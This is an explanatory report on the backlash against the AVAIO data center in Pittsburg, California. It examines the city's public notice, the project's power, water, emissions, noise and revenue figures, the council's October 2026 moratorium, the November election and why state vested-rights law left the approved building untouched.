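Vice Mayor Angelica Lopez scolded the audience at the meeting for being "rude as hell", and that evening she received what Contra Costa News called an apparent death threat. Burkholder wrote that a video had captured the threat. Neither the news report nor his editorial quotes it or identifies the speaker, so it is hard to judge how serious it was.

In his 19 June editorial, Burkholder wrote that Lopez had misjudged the audience but was right that dozens of people had behaved badly. He also rejected two online rumors, writing that all five council members lived in Pittsburg and that they were not getting rich from their seats, which paid $500 a month.

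Five days after faulting the city for poor communication, Burkholder put more of the responsibility on residents. He argued that they needed to pay attention earlier, because officials have already made many of the key decisions by the time construction is near. He reminded them that they could still organize, seek a referendum or a recall, or vote the council out. But a referendum on the 2024 rezoning was no longer realistic, since California gives opponents of a city ordinance only 30 days to file a petition against it. A recall or the November election could change the council, but neither would by itself undo an approval.

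### The workshop, the web page and the meeting of 3 August

On 16 June, the day after the meeting, the city announced that it would hold a workshop on data centers at a future council meeting. The city attributed the decision to the mayor and council in its notice, which appears in Contra Costa News' *Pittsburg Data Center to Return to City Council Agenda* (2026). It promised to post the agenda ten days ahead at City Hall, at the library and on its website, and to announce the meeting on social media. State law requires only 72 hours' notice of the agenda for a regular council meeting.

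By the end of June the city had also built a web page about the project, with answers to common questions, the environmental studies and a list of approvals. Davis wrote that the page responded to all the concerns staff had heard on 15 June. He promised to publish the city's financial agreements with AVAIO and took up a resident's suggestion of a public dashboard on the data center's operations once it opened. A dashboard would make it easier to hold AVAIO to its commitments, but it was not a concession to people who opposed the data center entirely.

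The page's introduction invites residents to "participate in the review process" as the project advances. That wording may have raised false hopes. City Manager Darin Gale, who took the job long after the approval, told KQED that Phase 1 was approved and needed only additional permits.

On 8 July the city announced that staff would instead hold the workshop on Zoom, on Thursday 30 July at 6 p.m., and would update the council on 3 August. Staff asked residents to email questions in advance so that they could answer all of them. In the announcement (City of Pittsburg, 2026), Councilmember Jelani Killings acknowledged a need for "a deeper conversation" with the community. He described the workshop as a way to educate residents about the city's policies and projects and to answer their questions.

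The evening Zoom session, which was recorded for those who missed it, was easier to attend than a meeting in a crowded council chamber, but residents met with city staff instead of the elected members they wanted to hear from. Killings's description suggests that the city saw the problem mainly as a lack of information. More information would not resolve the objections of residents who understood the project and still opposed it.

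Before the August meeting, KQED reported that no council member had publicly taken a position on the project since the backlash grew. In a 2025 statement, Councilmember Juan Antonio Banales had described the project as part of the city's effort to bring in jobs. Perkins recalled that after a June meeting, Killings suggested to her that Pittsburg was different from Oakley and Brentwood because it had its own power company, which would supply the data center. In both of those cities, an elected leader had called for the council to consider a ban after residents protested, but nobody on Pittsburg's council had done so.

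Opponents planned to rally at the meeting on Monday 3 August. KQED called it a special meeting, though the city had announced the update as part of a regular one. The agenda item covered data center policy, the AVAIO project and "direction to staff". This means instructing city employees, for example to research an issue or draft an ordinance, and does not itself change the law.

It is unclear what direction the council gave that night. It evidently did not adopt a moratorium under Section 65858, because it would then have needed to extend that moratorium in the fall and could not have started a new 45-day one on 26 October for the same reasons. Any instruction about new data centers was therefore probably for further study or drafting, and residents waited another 12 weeks for a binding vote.

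### The dispute over public notice

Perkins told KQED that the city and council had been "very quiet" and that this frightened many residents. She and others also considered the name Pittsburg Technology Park misleading. Gale partly conceded the point at a public meeting, saying that the city now called the project the AVAIO Data Center Project to be more transparent. The old name suited a three-phase plan that might include warehouses or factories, but it poorly described Phase 1, the only building that AVAIO had designed in detail.

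Residents could not attend meetings of the council's subcommittee on data centers and hydrogen either. Its two members were Killings and Banales. KQED described the group as an ad hoc advisory committee, which put it outside the state's transparency laws. California's open-meeting law exempts temporary advisory committees made up only of council members if they are less than a majority of the council, and this one had two of the five members.

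The exemption does not cover standing committees, which have continuing responsibility for a subject. A committee on data centers and hydrogen could arguably become one if it continued indefinitely. Even if the arrangement was lawful, it let two of the people who would vote on data center policy discuss it in private with each other and with staff, while residents had 90 seconds each at a public meeting.

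The city said it had met every legal requirement and "went beyond the minimum noticing the law requires". Davis told Local News Matters that staff had gone "above and beyond" through public hearings and email blasts. Local News Matters also reported that the city had met the legal requirements, and opponents mostly complained about how few people the required notices reach.

Unlike the notice for the 2024 council hearing, the City of Pittsburg's notice for the December 2025 hearing on the building's design stated plainly that the request was to construct a data center. But the hearing was at 1:30 p.m. on a Thursday, before the zoning administrator in a City Hall conference room. The city posted the notice on its news page on 5 December, only six days ahead, according to its *Public Notices* (2025), though it may have mailed copies earlier.

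The municipal code requires the city to notify property owners within at least 300 feet of the edge of a project site. That rule leaves out renters and almost everyone else in the surrounding neighborhoods. Some homeowners may have been close enough to get a letter, but a family a few streets away would not have received one, though they could reasonably care about a three-story building with 37 diesel generators.

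Both sides were therefore largely right about the facts. The city had given more notice than it had to, but most residents could have missed all of it without being careless. The sign that speakers asked for in June would have cost little, and anyone driving past on West Leland Road would have seen it.

### Kobata's account and the reported pause in September

In September Councilmember Arlene Kobata told NBC Bay Area about a physical confrontation over the project. She said a woman approached her angrily at a public event, then grabbed her and shoved her several times as the two exchanged heated words. Kobata also said that she and others involved with the project had been harassed, including through emails and death threats. Maxwell's 18 September account of the interview did not include the woman's version of events or link her to the coalition. At the June meeting Perkins had told the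 council that many residents were asking for communication, not conflict.

Kobata joined the council after the data center was approved, but she had served on the planning commission and supported the project as complying with California's environmental rules. She said the threats had not changed her view that it would not harm the community or drain local resources, and that she intended to keep speaking in its favor. Her interview ended the public silence that KQED had described in August. Mayor Adams condemned the threats and said residents should be able to oppose the project without violence.

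Maxwell also wrote that the city had "reportedly paused further action on the development" while it did more community outreach. She did not say which actions the city had stopped, or mention a vote, an order or a date for the pause.

The pause most likely meant that the city was putting off further steps of its own while it talked to residents, a voluntary arrangement that it could end at any time. The pause did not cancel any approvals, and the council did not adopt a moratorium under Section 65858 until October. The council had little left to pause, because the specific plan did not call for another council vote on Phase 1. City staff could in theory have held up the remaining permits, but that would have been a serious step against a developer with an approved project, and Maxwell did not report that they had done so.

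Hughes reported that in late October opponents were still urging the council to halt the data center, so they do not seem to have believed that the September pause had stopped it.

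## What the data center would use, emit and pay

Residents who opposed the project worried about their power bills, the water supply, air quality, noise and home values. City officials answered with figures, many of which trace back to the *Application for Small Power Plant Exemption* (2024) that AVAIO's subsidiary Pittsburg Data Hub filed with the California Energy Commission. The application covers only Phase 1.

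It is also an appendix to the City of Pittsburg's *Draft Program Environmental Impact Report for the Pittsburg Technology Park Specific Plan* (2024), whose own analysis is more general. WSP, the consulting firm that prepared the EIR, assumed that Phases 2 and 3 would be 80% manufacturing or industrial space and 20% offices, with no data centers. The city's figures therefore cover one data center rather than a campus of three.

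WSP did compare that one data center with the full plan. It scored several alternatives on 15 environmental subjects, giving 1 for better than the full plan, 2 for the same and 3 for worse. Building the data center and leaving the other 54 acres vacant scored 23, compared with 30 for the full plan and 18 for building nothing. When building nothing is the best option environmentally, state law requires an EIR to name a second choice, and WSP named the data center alone. The scoring is crude because it gives a slightly better view the same weight as far cleaner air, and it mostly shows that one building does less harm than three.

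### Electricity

AVAIO advertises 99 MW of capacity. A building that drew 99 MW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use about 867,000 megawatt-hours.

Perseus would probably use less. Its computers would need up to 60 MW, and cooling and other equipment would add to that. Pittsburg Data Hub calculated that the whole building would draw 92 MW in weather as hot as the hottest hour of the past 20 years, and 71.4 MW in average conditions with the computers at full load. It expected actual demand to be lower, because tenants typically use 85% to 90% of the power they lease.

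The table compares these loads with household use, at 6,000 kilowatt-hours a year for each home, a round figure for California.

| Load | What it represents | Megawatt-hours a year | Equivalent homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71.4 MW | Phase 1, computers at full load in average weather | 625,000 | 104,000 |
| 99 MW | Phase 1, advertised capacity used all year | 867,000 | 145,000 |
| 500 MW | Possible later expansion, used all year | 4,380,000 | 730,000 |

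Pittsburg has about 76,000 people, or perhaps 25,000 households. Even on the lowest estimate in the table, Phase 1 would use about four times as much electricity as all the homes in the city. Neither the EIR nor the Energy Commission's study covers an expansion to 500 MW.

Residents feared that demand on this scale would raise their bills or make blackouts more likely. Davis, the city's development director, replied in his June email that the data center "does not draw from the utility that serves your home". PG&E supplies the homes, and the city's Pittsburg Power Company would supply the data center.

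The Pittsburg Power Company's existing customers are nearly 400 homes and nearly 300 businesses on Mare Island, a former naval shipyard in the city of Vallejo, according to ABC7 News' *Massive data center projects spark backlash and protest from Pittsburg and Gilroy* (2026). In CoStar's *Developers look to new frontiers for data centers*, AVAIO said it had looked to Pittsburg partly because the city's utility tends to charge less than PG&E. In a sales flyer, AVAIO offered future tenants "low-cost power" and noted that seven high-voltage lines run beside the site.

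The Pittsburg Power Company, the city's utility, would sell the data center its electricity, but PG&E's equipment would deliver it. A city utility can sell electricity without owning power plants or long-distance lines by buying power from generators or on the wholesale market and paying to move it over other companies' lines. PG&E's switching station would connect the site to one of its 230-kilovolt transmission lines, and AVAIO's substation would lower the voltage for the building.

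Davis wrote that the homes and the data center would be on separate transmission lines and would share no distribution lines, the lower-voltage wires that run through neighborhoods. That arrangement would give residents some protection. The data center should not overload the wires on nearby streets, and PG&E's customers would not pay for the power that the Pittsburg Power Company buys.

But both utilities depend on the same regional grid and wholesale market. Davis's argument implies this. AVAIO is to pay for about $100 million in grid upgrades, which the city expects to benefit PG&E's customers too, and they could not benefit if the two systems were fully separate. If California ran short of power, the data center would add to the shortage whichever utility served it. Its demand would also peak on the hottest days, when residents run their air conditioners.

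Phase 1's 92 MW is still only about 0.2% of California's peak demand of around 50,000 MW, too little to move wholesale prices much. Davis was therefore probably right that Phase 1 would have little effect on household bills, but more because the grid is so large than because the lines are separate. An expansion to 500 MW would add about 1% to the peak, and other developers want to connect data centers to the same grid.

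The list of upgrades came from a study that the Pittsburg Power Company completed with PG&E. Davis argued that PG&E gained the most from the deal, because AVAIO would pay for work that PG&E would otherwise have to do later and charge to its customers. That is plausible if AVAIO bears the cost permanently, but utilities sometimes refund a large customer's payments for shared equipment over several years and recover the money through everyone's rates. Whether that could happen here depends on the terms of the connection agreement.

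Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on whether data centers raise electricity bills. Kyri Baker, an energy expert at the University of Colorado, told ABC7 News that household bills had risen in some areas with data centers, but that some studies showed prices could also fall. A large new customer can lower other customers' bills by helping to pay for existing lines, but it can also raise them if utilities have to build new lines and plants or buy more expensive power.

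Davis contrasted Pittsburg with Santa Clara, where he said data centers had raised residents' rates. Santa Clara's city utility serves both homes and data centers, and data centers use about 60% of the city's power, according to CoStar. The utility's chief, Manuel Pineda, warned the city council in 2024 that the utility could not supply every data center then applying to build there.

Customers on Mare Island would share an electric utility, the city-owned Pittsburg Power Company, with the data center, but Pittsburg's homes would not. Those customers and the city could lose money if the company signed long contracts to buy power and the data center's tenant then left. The city has promised that the tenant will pay for all the energy it uses. To cover the risk of an early departure, the contract would also need to make the tenant pay for energy it had promised to buy but did not use.

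### Water

Some residents had heard that data centers use millions of gallons of water a day. Christina Webster, 19, told the council that this one would increase water consumption and replace grassland. Davis answered that Phase 1 would need about 58,000 gallons of recycled water, compared with roughly 270,000 for the old golf course.

He gave no unit of time for either number. Pittsburg Data Hub listed the data center's demand as 58,407 gallons a day, or about 21 million gallons a year. His comparison works only if the golf course figure is also daily, in which case the course used nearly five times as much water.

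About 41,000 of the 58,407 gallons would go to the computer halls and 17,000 to landscaping. Delta Diablo, the local wastewater agency, would supply the recycled water. The City of Pittsburg put the agency's recycled water supply at more than 9,600 acre-feet a year, or about 8.6 million gallons a day. Phase 1 would use roughly 0.7% of that, which is consistent with Davis's figure of "less than 1%".

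The cooling design keeps water use this low. Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, which they have to replace. Perseus would use air-cooled chillers, which work somewhat like a home air conditioner, releasing heat through coils and fans. AVAIO's engineers sized the chillers to carry the full load with no water. The water that circulates between the chillers and the building stays in a closed loop.

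The 41,000 gallons are mainly for an optional system that sprays water on the chillers' coils in hot weather. The rest would keep the air in the computer halls from getting too dry. Filtering the recycled water before use would send about a quarter of the incoming supply down the drain.

A yearly average also doesn't show peak daily water use. If the computer halls used their whole year's supply in the hottest 120 days, they would need about 125,000 gallons on each of those days, about three times the average. In summer, the golf course would also have needed more water than its yearly average.

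Davis wrote that AVAIO no longer planned to spray the equipment, so actual water use should be well below the EIR's figure. But the data center would use more electricity, because the spray is meant to reduce the power the compressors and fans need. The city presented the change simply as an improvement.

Davis overstated when he told the resident that the project had "no connection to residents' drinking water". The building would use only about 200 gallons of drinking water a day indoors, but the tank that would supply its recycled water also has a backup connection to the drinking water system, as both the application and the EIR disclose. An air gap stops recycled water from flowing back into the drinking supply. If Delta Diablo could not deliver enough recycled water, the data center could draw drinking water through the backup, and the settlement exempts such a shortage from its recycled-water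 rule.

Phase 1 would use far less water than the feared millions of gallons a day. Later phases could need much more than Phase 1. If cooling water use grew in proportion to power, a 500 MW campus with the same spray system would use about 210,000 gallons a day in its computer halls, somewhat less than the golf course used.

### Greenhouse gases

The city has most often put the data center's greenhouse gas emissions at 4,209 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, a measure that combines gases according to how much they warm the climate. Davis compared that figure with the 10,000-ton threshold that the Bay Area's air district uses to decide whether a source's emissions are significant.

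The 4,209 tons come only from the 37 diesel generators in Phase 1. AVAIO's consultants calculated 2,862 tons a year, with each generator running 34 hours for testing and maintenance. Scaling that to 50 hours gives the city's figure of 4,209. Davis called 50 hours a likely overestimate.

The estimate does not include a long blackout. At full power, all 37 generators would emit about 84 tons an hour, so they would have to run for about 119 hours, or five days straight, to reach 10,000 tons. The site would store enough diesel for a little over one day at full demand, so AVAIO would need fuel deliveries to run them that long. The city said the project's transmission line had not lost power in more than ten years, but AVAIO has since moved the connection to another line. The generators are therefore unlikely to exceed the greenhouse gas threshold.

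The electricity matters far more. The table shows the estimates for Phase 1 in Pittsburg Data Hub's application, in metric tons a year.

| Source of emissions | Tons a year |
|---|---|
| Electricity, without the carbon-free requirement | 80,216 |
| Electricity, with the requirement | 0 |
| Generator testing, 34 hours each | 2,862 |
| Vehicle trips | 433 |
| Waste | 183 |
| Leaks of refrigerant from the chillers | 142 |
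| Water use | 33 |
| Landscaping | 7 |

Without the requirement, the data center's electricity would cause about 19 times the emissions in the city's figure for the generators. The air district's 10,000-ton threshold covers equipment that burns fuel on the site, so the comparison correctly left out electricity. But a resident who heard only about the 4,209 tons would not learn how much the data center's emissions depend on where it gets its power.

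AVAIO's consultants counted emissions from the project's electricity as zero because the project must use carbon-free power. But the settlement lets the owner meet that requirement by buying renewable energy credits. Davis argued that the credits help pay for new renewable projects and that the city audits its utility's purchases every year. Buying credits may well reduce emissions if they come from a new solar farm, but it does much less if the farm would have run anyway.

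Even the estimate of 80,216 tons may be too low if the data center doesn't use carbon-free power. The consultants based that number on PG&E's electricity, nearly half of which came from nuclear plants in 2022 and less than 5% from natural gas, but the Pittsburg Power Company would buy its own power. If all of it came from gas plants, which emit about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, a building using 625,000 megawatt-hours a year would cause about 250,000 tons of emissions annually.

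### Diesel exhaust and local air pollution

Nitrogen oxides and fine particles are the pollutants that harm people who live near a generator. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog, and fine particles raise the risk of heart and lung disease. Davis's comparison with the 10,000-ton threshold covers carbon dioxide, which does not harm neighbors, so it does not measure the harmful pollution they would breathe.

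In a separate study, AVAIO's consultants found that the air near the site already exceeded two daily limits without the project's pollution, the federal one for fine particles and California's for slightly larger ones. They therefore compared the project's contribution with "significant impact levels", amounts so small that regulators do not consider them to cause or worsen a violation. The project's contribution was below those levels.

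This standard method assesses a single building fairly, but it is less satisfying to people who live near several sources of pollution, because each source can pass while the total stays too high. KQED described Pittsburg's steel mill and power plant as part of the background to the opposition. Davis, by contrast, wrote that environmental rules had helped push U.S. Steel and the chemical company Corteva to close operations in Pittsburg, and that the same rules would now force AVAIO to keep its promises.

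The generators will have exhaust treatment to remove much of the nitrogen oxides, and AVAIO plans to burn renewable diesel when it is available. The consultants also relied on air district rules that require the owner to offset the remaining nitrogen oxides with reductions elsewhere. Those reductions improve the region's air, but not necessarily the air next to the site.

For the plant's operation, the consultants modeled only generator testing and maintenance. In a blackout, all the generators would start together and might run for hours, possibly during a heat wave or wildfire, when the air is already bad. This would be rare, but neighbors have more reason to worry about it than about routine testing. The California Energy Commission still found that the project would have no significant environmental effect with the mitigation measures in place.

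### Noise

Baker told ABC7 News that data centers are noisy mainly because of their fans, which run almost around the clock. City officials wrote mostly about the generators. They said each would run no more than about 50 hours a year and would sit inside its own enclosure and a second outer structure, on the side of the building away from the homes.

The chillers have to run whenever the computers do, so those arguments do not apply to them. The plans for Pittsburg Data Hub included 72 chillers. The city said the closed-loop system avoids the large evaporative cooling fans common at other data centers, but air-cooled chillers also have fans, as well as compressors. AVAIO's plans put mechanical equipment on a roof platform behind a sound-absorbing screen, and the settlement calls for quieter fans.

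The city also assured residents that the EIR had found the added noise would be "imperceptible" at the nearby homes, school and church. Davis wrote that the consultants had taken readings closer to the site than most of those places. But the city rated noise as potentially significant without mitigation. If a developer could not show that it would meet the noise limits, the EIR required it to submit a detailed plan with measures such as quieter fans, silencers, louvers and sound barriers. The prediction of imperceptible noise therefore depends on equipment that AVAIO has not yet installed and that the city has not checked.

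The official descriptions of the site differ in some details. AVAIO's 2024 application set the building at least 400 feet from the nearest residential property, which agrees with Davis. Elsewhere it put the nearest home about 400 feet from the site boundary, which would place the home farther from the building. The application also described a generator yard with a partial metal screen at its western end, so the outer structure in the city's account was either a later improvement or an overstated description of that screen.

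The EIR assumed no more than 15 truck trips a day and required a new noise study if a later developer expected more. It did not estimate the noise from three data centers side by side, each with its own chillers.

### Taxes and other revenue

City officials supported the project mainly for the revenue it would bring. Davis wrote that Pittsburg is constantly short of money and collects less in sales and property taxes than other cities. He told ABC7 News that the revenue could help pave roads and pay for youth soccer fields.

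His email gave the example of a $1 billion project. California's basic property tax is 1% of assessed value, so the project would pay $10 million a year. The city would get 18.3% of that, or $1.83 million, and the county fire district 14.25%, or $1.425 million. The remaining two-thirds or so would go to schools, the county and other agencies.

City Manager Darin Gale later gave a lower figure for the city, $1.36 million a year. Davis had called his own numbers quick, round estimates, and a lower assessed value would explain the difference. At a share of 18.3%, $1.36 million corresponds to a project worth about $743 million. That is close to the $800 million in CommercialSearch's headline, a value that would bring the city about $1.46 million.

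Gale's figure comes to about $18 a year for each Pittsburg resident, and Davis's to about $24. Either total would pay for some paving or a few city employees but would not transform the city's finances. The total would also change over time, because servers lose value quickly and their assessed value falls until the tenants replace them.

Pittsburg could also receive sales tax, because California taxes purchases of servers and other equipment and some of the money goes to local governments. Data center chips are expensive, so the tax could produce a large payment when the center opens and another each time the tenants upgrade. The city's share would depend on where the state considers each purchase to have taken place, so a large order might not bring the city a large payment.

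The city could also make money by selling the electricity. If the Pittsburg Power Company earned $3 on each megawatt-hour, sales of 625,000 megawatt-hours would bring in about $1.9 million a year, slightly more than the property tax in Davis's example. The city therefore has a financial reason to want the data center to use more power, which Davis acknowledged, calling it a benefit "in a maybe somewhat perverse way". The low electricity rates that AVAIO advertises to tenants would reduce the city's earnings.

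Santa Clara, one of the country's leading data center hubs, gives an idea of the revenue possible on a much larger scale. Its electric utility pays about $33 million a year into the city's general fund, including about $16 million from data centers, according to the undated fact sheet *Data Centers in the City of Santa Clara*. Santa Clara has many data centers on its own grid, while Pittsburg has approved one.

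### Jobs

Supporters of the project have said it would create 1,000 construction jobs. Pittsburg Data Hub expected an average of about 100 workers on the site over 18 months, with about 150 at the busiest time. That average is equivalent to about 150 full-time jobs lasting one year each. The figure of 1,000 might still be accurate if it counted everyone who worked there for even a few weeks, or people who made equipment elsewhere.

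Construction would provide valuable work for local electricians, pipefitters and other trades, whose unions supported the project, but that work would end when the building opened. AVAIO expects 20 to 30 permanent employees after that. The City of Pittsburg allowed for 60 in its environmental impact report.

For Phases 2 and 3, WSP assumed one employee for every 500 square feet. At that rate, a building the size of Perseus would employ almost 700 people. That estimate may be optimistic, especially for a warehouse, but it shows the jobs the city gave up by putting a data center on the land. In return, the city got a building that causes little traffic and brings in high property taxes per worker.

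Davis also expected the data center to create jobs indirectly by attracting companies that wanted to be close to it. Most users of a data center do not need to be nearby, since they reach it over the internet. Some technical firms might come, but the building's presence alone is not enough evidence to estimate how many.

### Home values

Homeowners feared that a large industrial building would make their houses harder to sell. Property value is not an environmental effect under CEQA, so the EIR did not cover it. In his email, which Contra Costa News published, Davis wrote that he had found more evidence of home prices rising near data centers than falling. He cited a recent George Mason University study, which found that homes closer to data centers tended to sell for more. The university is in northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the country.

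The explanation he quoted from the study weakens his case. According to that passage, data centers tend to go where there are good roads, reliable utilities, jobs and airports, which home buyers also want. If so, homes near data centers may cost more because of the location, even if the data centers added nothing or lowered prices somewhat. Pittsburg's roads and power lines were there before AVAIO arrived, so nearby homes already have whatever value those add.

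Davis added that more high-paying local jobs would push up home prices, but so few permanent jobs are unlikely to raise them much in a city this size. He had better grounds for telling the resident that the data center would not raise her property taxes, because California limits how fast a home's assessed value can rise while the same owner keeps it.

The effect on home prices will probably depend on how close a home is to the data center and how well the noise controls work. A house two miles away might gain slightly from better-funded city services, while one 400 feet away could lose value if the owner can hear the chillers at night. A regional average would miss that difference, so a more useful study would track sale prices before and after a data center opened, comparing the nearest streets with similar streets farther away.

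## The vote of 26 October 2026 and the weeks after it

Pittsburg's council adopted the moratorium on Monday, 26 October, at what Quintana reported was a special meeting. Its regular meetings normally fall on the first and third Mondays of the month, and the next regular date was 2 November. Under California's open-meeting law, the mayor or a majority of the council can call a special meeting with 24 hours' notice, so either Mayor Dionne Adams or at least three of the five members chose not to wait.

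Waiting would have delayed the vote by a week, to 2 November, the day before the city election. On 7 October Food & Water Action had endorsed three challengers who were campaigning against data centers. There is only circumstantial evidence that the incumbents wanted something to show voters. They may have had reasons unrelated to the election, since city staff had been due to take direction on data center policy since August, and Richmond, another industrial city in the county, had adopted its own moratorium in September. KQED later reported that Pittsburg acted after criticism from community members, which is consistent with either explanation.

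The council could pass the moratorium at a special meeting because it was an urgency ordinance, which a California city council can introduce and pass on the same night. A council can pass most other ordinances only at a regular meeting, at least five days after introducing them.

### What the council paused

Hughes described the measure both as a moratorium on any new data center construction and as one on future construction phases. A moratorium on future phases would apply to the 54 acres south of the Contra Costa Canal, where AVAIO may build Phases 2 and 3, while one on any new data center would also stop other developers elsewhere in the city. Quintana's report supports the broader reading because it refers to "new data centers".

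The pause stopped the zoning administrator from approving a data center south of the canal under the 2024 specific plan, at least if AVAIO had no earlier right to that approval. A factory could still go ahead there, and so could a warehouse once it had the new environmental impact report that the settlement requires.

All the council members voted for the pause, including Arlene Kobata, who had publicly defended Perseus, the approved data center, a month earlier. Adams had been on the council when it approved the project 5–0. The pause did not affect Perseus, so a member could support that project and still want better rules before the city approved a second data center.

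### The protest at the meeting

Hughes reported that many residents had come to urge officials to halt Perseus. Opponents called the pause useless because it did not apply to Perseus.

The council probably could not have given them what they wanted that night, even if they had persuaded every member. At a special meeting, a council may act only on the business listed in the notice. Unless the notice for 26 October also listed the Perseus approvals, a vote to suspend or revoke those approvals would have been unlawful. The public may speak about a listed item before the council decides it, but the council cannot add another item in response.

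In July 2026 the City of Pittsburg still described Perseus on its project page as "a proposed data center project" that was advancing "through City review". Residents who relied on that page could reasonably have expected a council vote to stop the project.

The pause was also much shorter than the two-year moratorium Mark Linde had requested in June, according to ABC7 News' *Hundreds show up at Pittsburg City Council meeting opposing data center development*. The council could reach two years only by extending the pause later, though it could have promised that night to seek extensions.

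Police escorted protesters out of the meeting, which is different from arresting them. California law allows the chair of a council meeting to have someone removed for actually disrupting it, normally after a warning, but not just for harshly criticizing the council. If removing individuals does not restore order, the council can clear the room and continue, but it must let reporters stay unless they took part in the disturbance.

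In June, when the crowd made it hard for AVAIO's John DeLacio to speak, Adams had called a recess. The use of police in October was more forceful, and it came at a meeting on a measure that was supposed to address residents' concerns.

### The election of 3 November

Eight days after the vote, Pittsburg held an election for three of the five council seats. At least eleven people ran, judging by the names listed with *Incumbents Adams, Kobata and newcomer Shephard lead for 3 Pittsburg council seats* (Brown, 2026).

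The data center was clearly an issue in the election. At least six of the eleven candidates had criticized the project or the city's handling of it, or had joined the campaign against more data centers. They included Linde, Amhari Perkins, who started the petition, and Pauline Johnson, another member of Perkins's coalition. Another was Wolfgang Croskey, the chamber of commerce president, who had blamed the June protest on a bad process. Food & Water Action endorsed the other two, Alvin Nelson and Sonja Shephard, along with Perkins.

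Food & Water Action is the political and lobbying arm of Food & Water Watch, a national advocacy group. Its California director, Nicole Ghio, said in the endorsement that Californians did not want data centers "in their neighborhoods raising their bills". Bove also listed water and quality of life among the candidates' concerns.

According to Bove, the three had pledged to fight future data center building. The council paused future data centers 19 days after the endorsement, so by election day the incumbents could claim to have acted on the issue. The challengers could reply that the council had waited until the last week of October and had not stopped any project already approved.

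Brown reported shortly before 1 a.m. on 4 November, less than five hours after the polls closed, that early results put Adams, Kobata and Shephard ahead. California counties keep counting mail ballots for days or weeks. If those leads held, voters re-elected both a mayor who had been on the council that approved Perseus and Perseus's most outspoken defender on the council, and added one of the candidates who campaigned against more data centers.

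The result is mixed and is limited evidence of what voters thought about the data center. Voters could choose up to three candidates, and at least five candidates had campaigned against the project or against more data centers. Opponents may have split their votes among them, while supporters of the incumbents had only two names to remember. Incumbents also tend to be better known, and people vote on many other issues, such as crime and roads.

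The moratorium's effect on the election is harder still to judge. California mails every registered voter a ballot about four weeks before a general election, so some residents had voted before the council met on 26 October. Others may have seen the pause as a useful first step or as a gesture to win votes. Without a poll, it is impossible to tell from the early totals how many voters were in each group.

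### Whether the council can extend the pause

As of 5 December, there were no public reports of a hearing or vote on extending the moratorium, which was due to expire on about 10 December.

The city had to prepare for an extension well before that date, because state law requires at least ten days' notice of the hearing. To hold it at the regular meeting on 7 December, the city had to give notice by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. For a hearing on 10 December, the deadline was 30 November, the day the council's written report was due. If the city missed both deadlines, it could no longer properly extend the pause before the pause ran out.

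The written report need not have taken long. When Oakley prepared its moratorium in April, its staff proposed that the city manager or someone the manager chose write the report, while the planning commission worked out in detail how to regulate data centers, according to Contra Costa News' *Oakley Agrees to Urgency Ordinance for Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). A similar division of work in Pittsburg would let the council meet its deadline with a short progress report while the detailed study continued.

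Permanent rules were unlikely to be ready before the moratorium expired on 10 December. Even with a finished draft on 26 October, the city would ordinarily have needed a planning commission hearing, a council hearing, two readings and a 30-day wait, which would almost certainly have run past that date. If the moratorium expired first, the 2024 plan would again govern data centers south of the canal.

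An extension seems to have enough support, though the council's membership may change around the time it votes. New members take office after the county certifies the results, usually in December. If the early results held, Shephard would join four of the five members who adopted the pause. An extension needs four votes, so it would fail only if at least one of those four turned against it.

A four-fifths vote would be harder to get if the members disagreed about the terms. Shephard might want a longer or broader pause, while Kobata might accept only a short extension. The council can choose an extension shorter than the legal maximum.

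### The approved site

The approved data center did not depend on any of these votes. As of 5 December, there were no public reports of new permits or construction at the site, or of a new lawsuit over it.

A CEQA lawsuit over the existing approvals would probably come too late. The latest approval on record came in February 2026, when the zoning administrator approved AVAIO's changes. If the city filed its notice promptly, the deadline to sue passed in March, about three months before Perkins started her petition. A future approval that raised new environmental questions could open a new period to sue, but only over that approval.

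AVAIO may still have trouble meeting its 2027 target. Its application allowed 18 months for construction, so a start in December 2026 would mean finishing in about June 2028, though power could reach the building before then.

The first building permit would be an important step for residents to watch. It would also begin the period AVAIO has to pay the first half of its climate payment under the settlement.

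## Why the pause left the approved data center alone, and whether it was useless

Perseus had its main approvals before the council voted on 26 October, but in California an approval does not by itself protect a project from later rules. Courts generally require a building permit, and there were no public reports that AVAIO had one, so it would have had little protection under that rule. Its protection probably came from the subdivision map the council approved in November 2024 along with the environmental report.

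Council members usually get legal advice in confidence, so City Attorney Donna Mooney's advice on Perseus may have differed from what the statutes and court rulings suggest. A cautious lawyer may warn against a step that a court would have allowed. City Manager Darin Gale told KQED that Phase 1 was approved, but that doesn't settle whether the council had the power to stop it.

### When a developer gains the right to build

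The general rule comes from *Avco Community Developers v. South Coast Regional Commission* (1976), a dispute over a planned community in Orange County. Part of the land was in the coastal zone, where a new state law required builders without a vested right to get a commission's permission from 1 February 1973. Avco had zoning, an approved subdivision map and a grading permit, and had spent more than $2 million on drains, streets and utilities, but it had no building permit. The California Supreme Court ruled that Avco had no vested right and so needed the commission's permission.

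Under *Avco*, a developer needs a building permit and must then do substantial work and take on substantial costs in good faith, relying on that permit. The judges worried that if zoning and site work were enough, a developer could freeze the rules for a large area long before designing any buildings.

The California Supreme Court applied the rule strictly in *Santa Monica Pines v. Rent Control Board* (1984). The owners of an apartment building wanted to convert it to condominiums without being subject to the city's new rent control. They claimed to have spent over $40,000 of an estimated $60,000 after the city approved their tentative map. The court found that they had spent only about $1,700 in reliance on the approval, which was too little to qualify.

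AVAIO's years of spending on studies and applications would not have helped it under these rulings. If AVAIO had held only a rezoning and a design approval in October, the council could probably have included Perseus in the moratorium, provided the council could make the required findings.

In 1984 the California Legislature gave developers a way to get protection earlier, the vesting tentative map. Under *Government Code section 66498.9*, developers should be able to rely on such a map before they spend money, without the risk of the same local agency later frustrating the project. Under *Government Code section 66498.1*, approval of the map itself creates the vested right, even if the developer has no building permit and has not started work.

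*Tentative and Vesting Tentative Maps*, a chapter of Pittsburg's municipal code, applies the state law locally. The developer may build under the ordinances, policies and standards in force when the city accepted its application as complete. The city may still refuse a later permit or add conditions to it if approving it unchanged would endanger residents' health or safety, or if state or federal law requires the city to do so.

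The first exception is narrower than the test for a moratorium. Under Section 65858 a council can cite a threat to public health, safety or *welfare*, but the exception for vesting maps omits welfare. Findings about electricity bills or the character of a neighborhood might therefore support a pause on new projects but not a refusal to let AVAIO build. The city would also have to explain why it considered the project dangerous when it had recorded, as recently as February 2026, that the project would have no significant effect on the environment. It could justify the reversal with new evidence about diesel exhaust or fire, but not with a change in public opinion.

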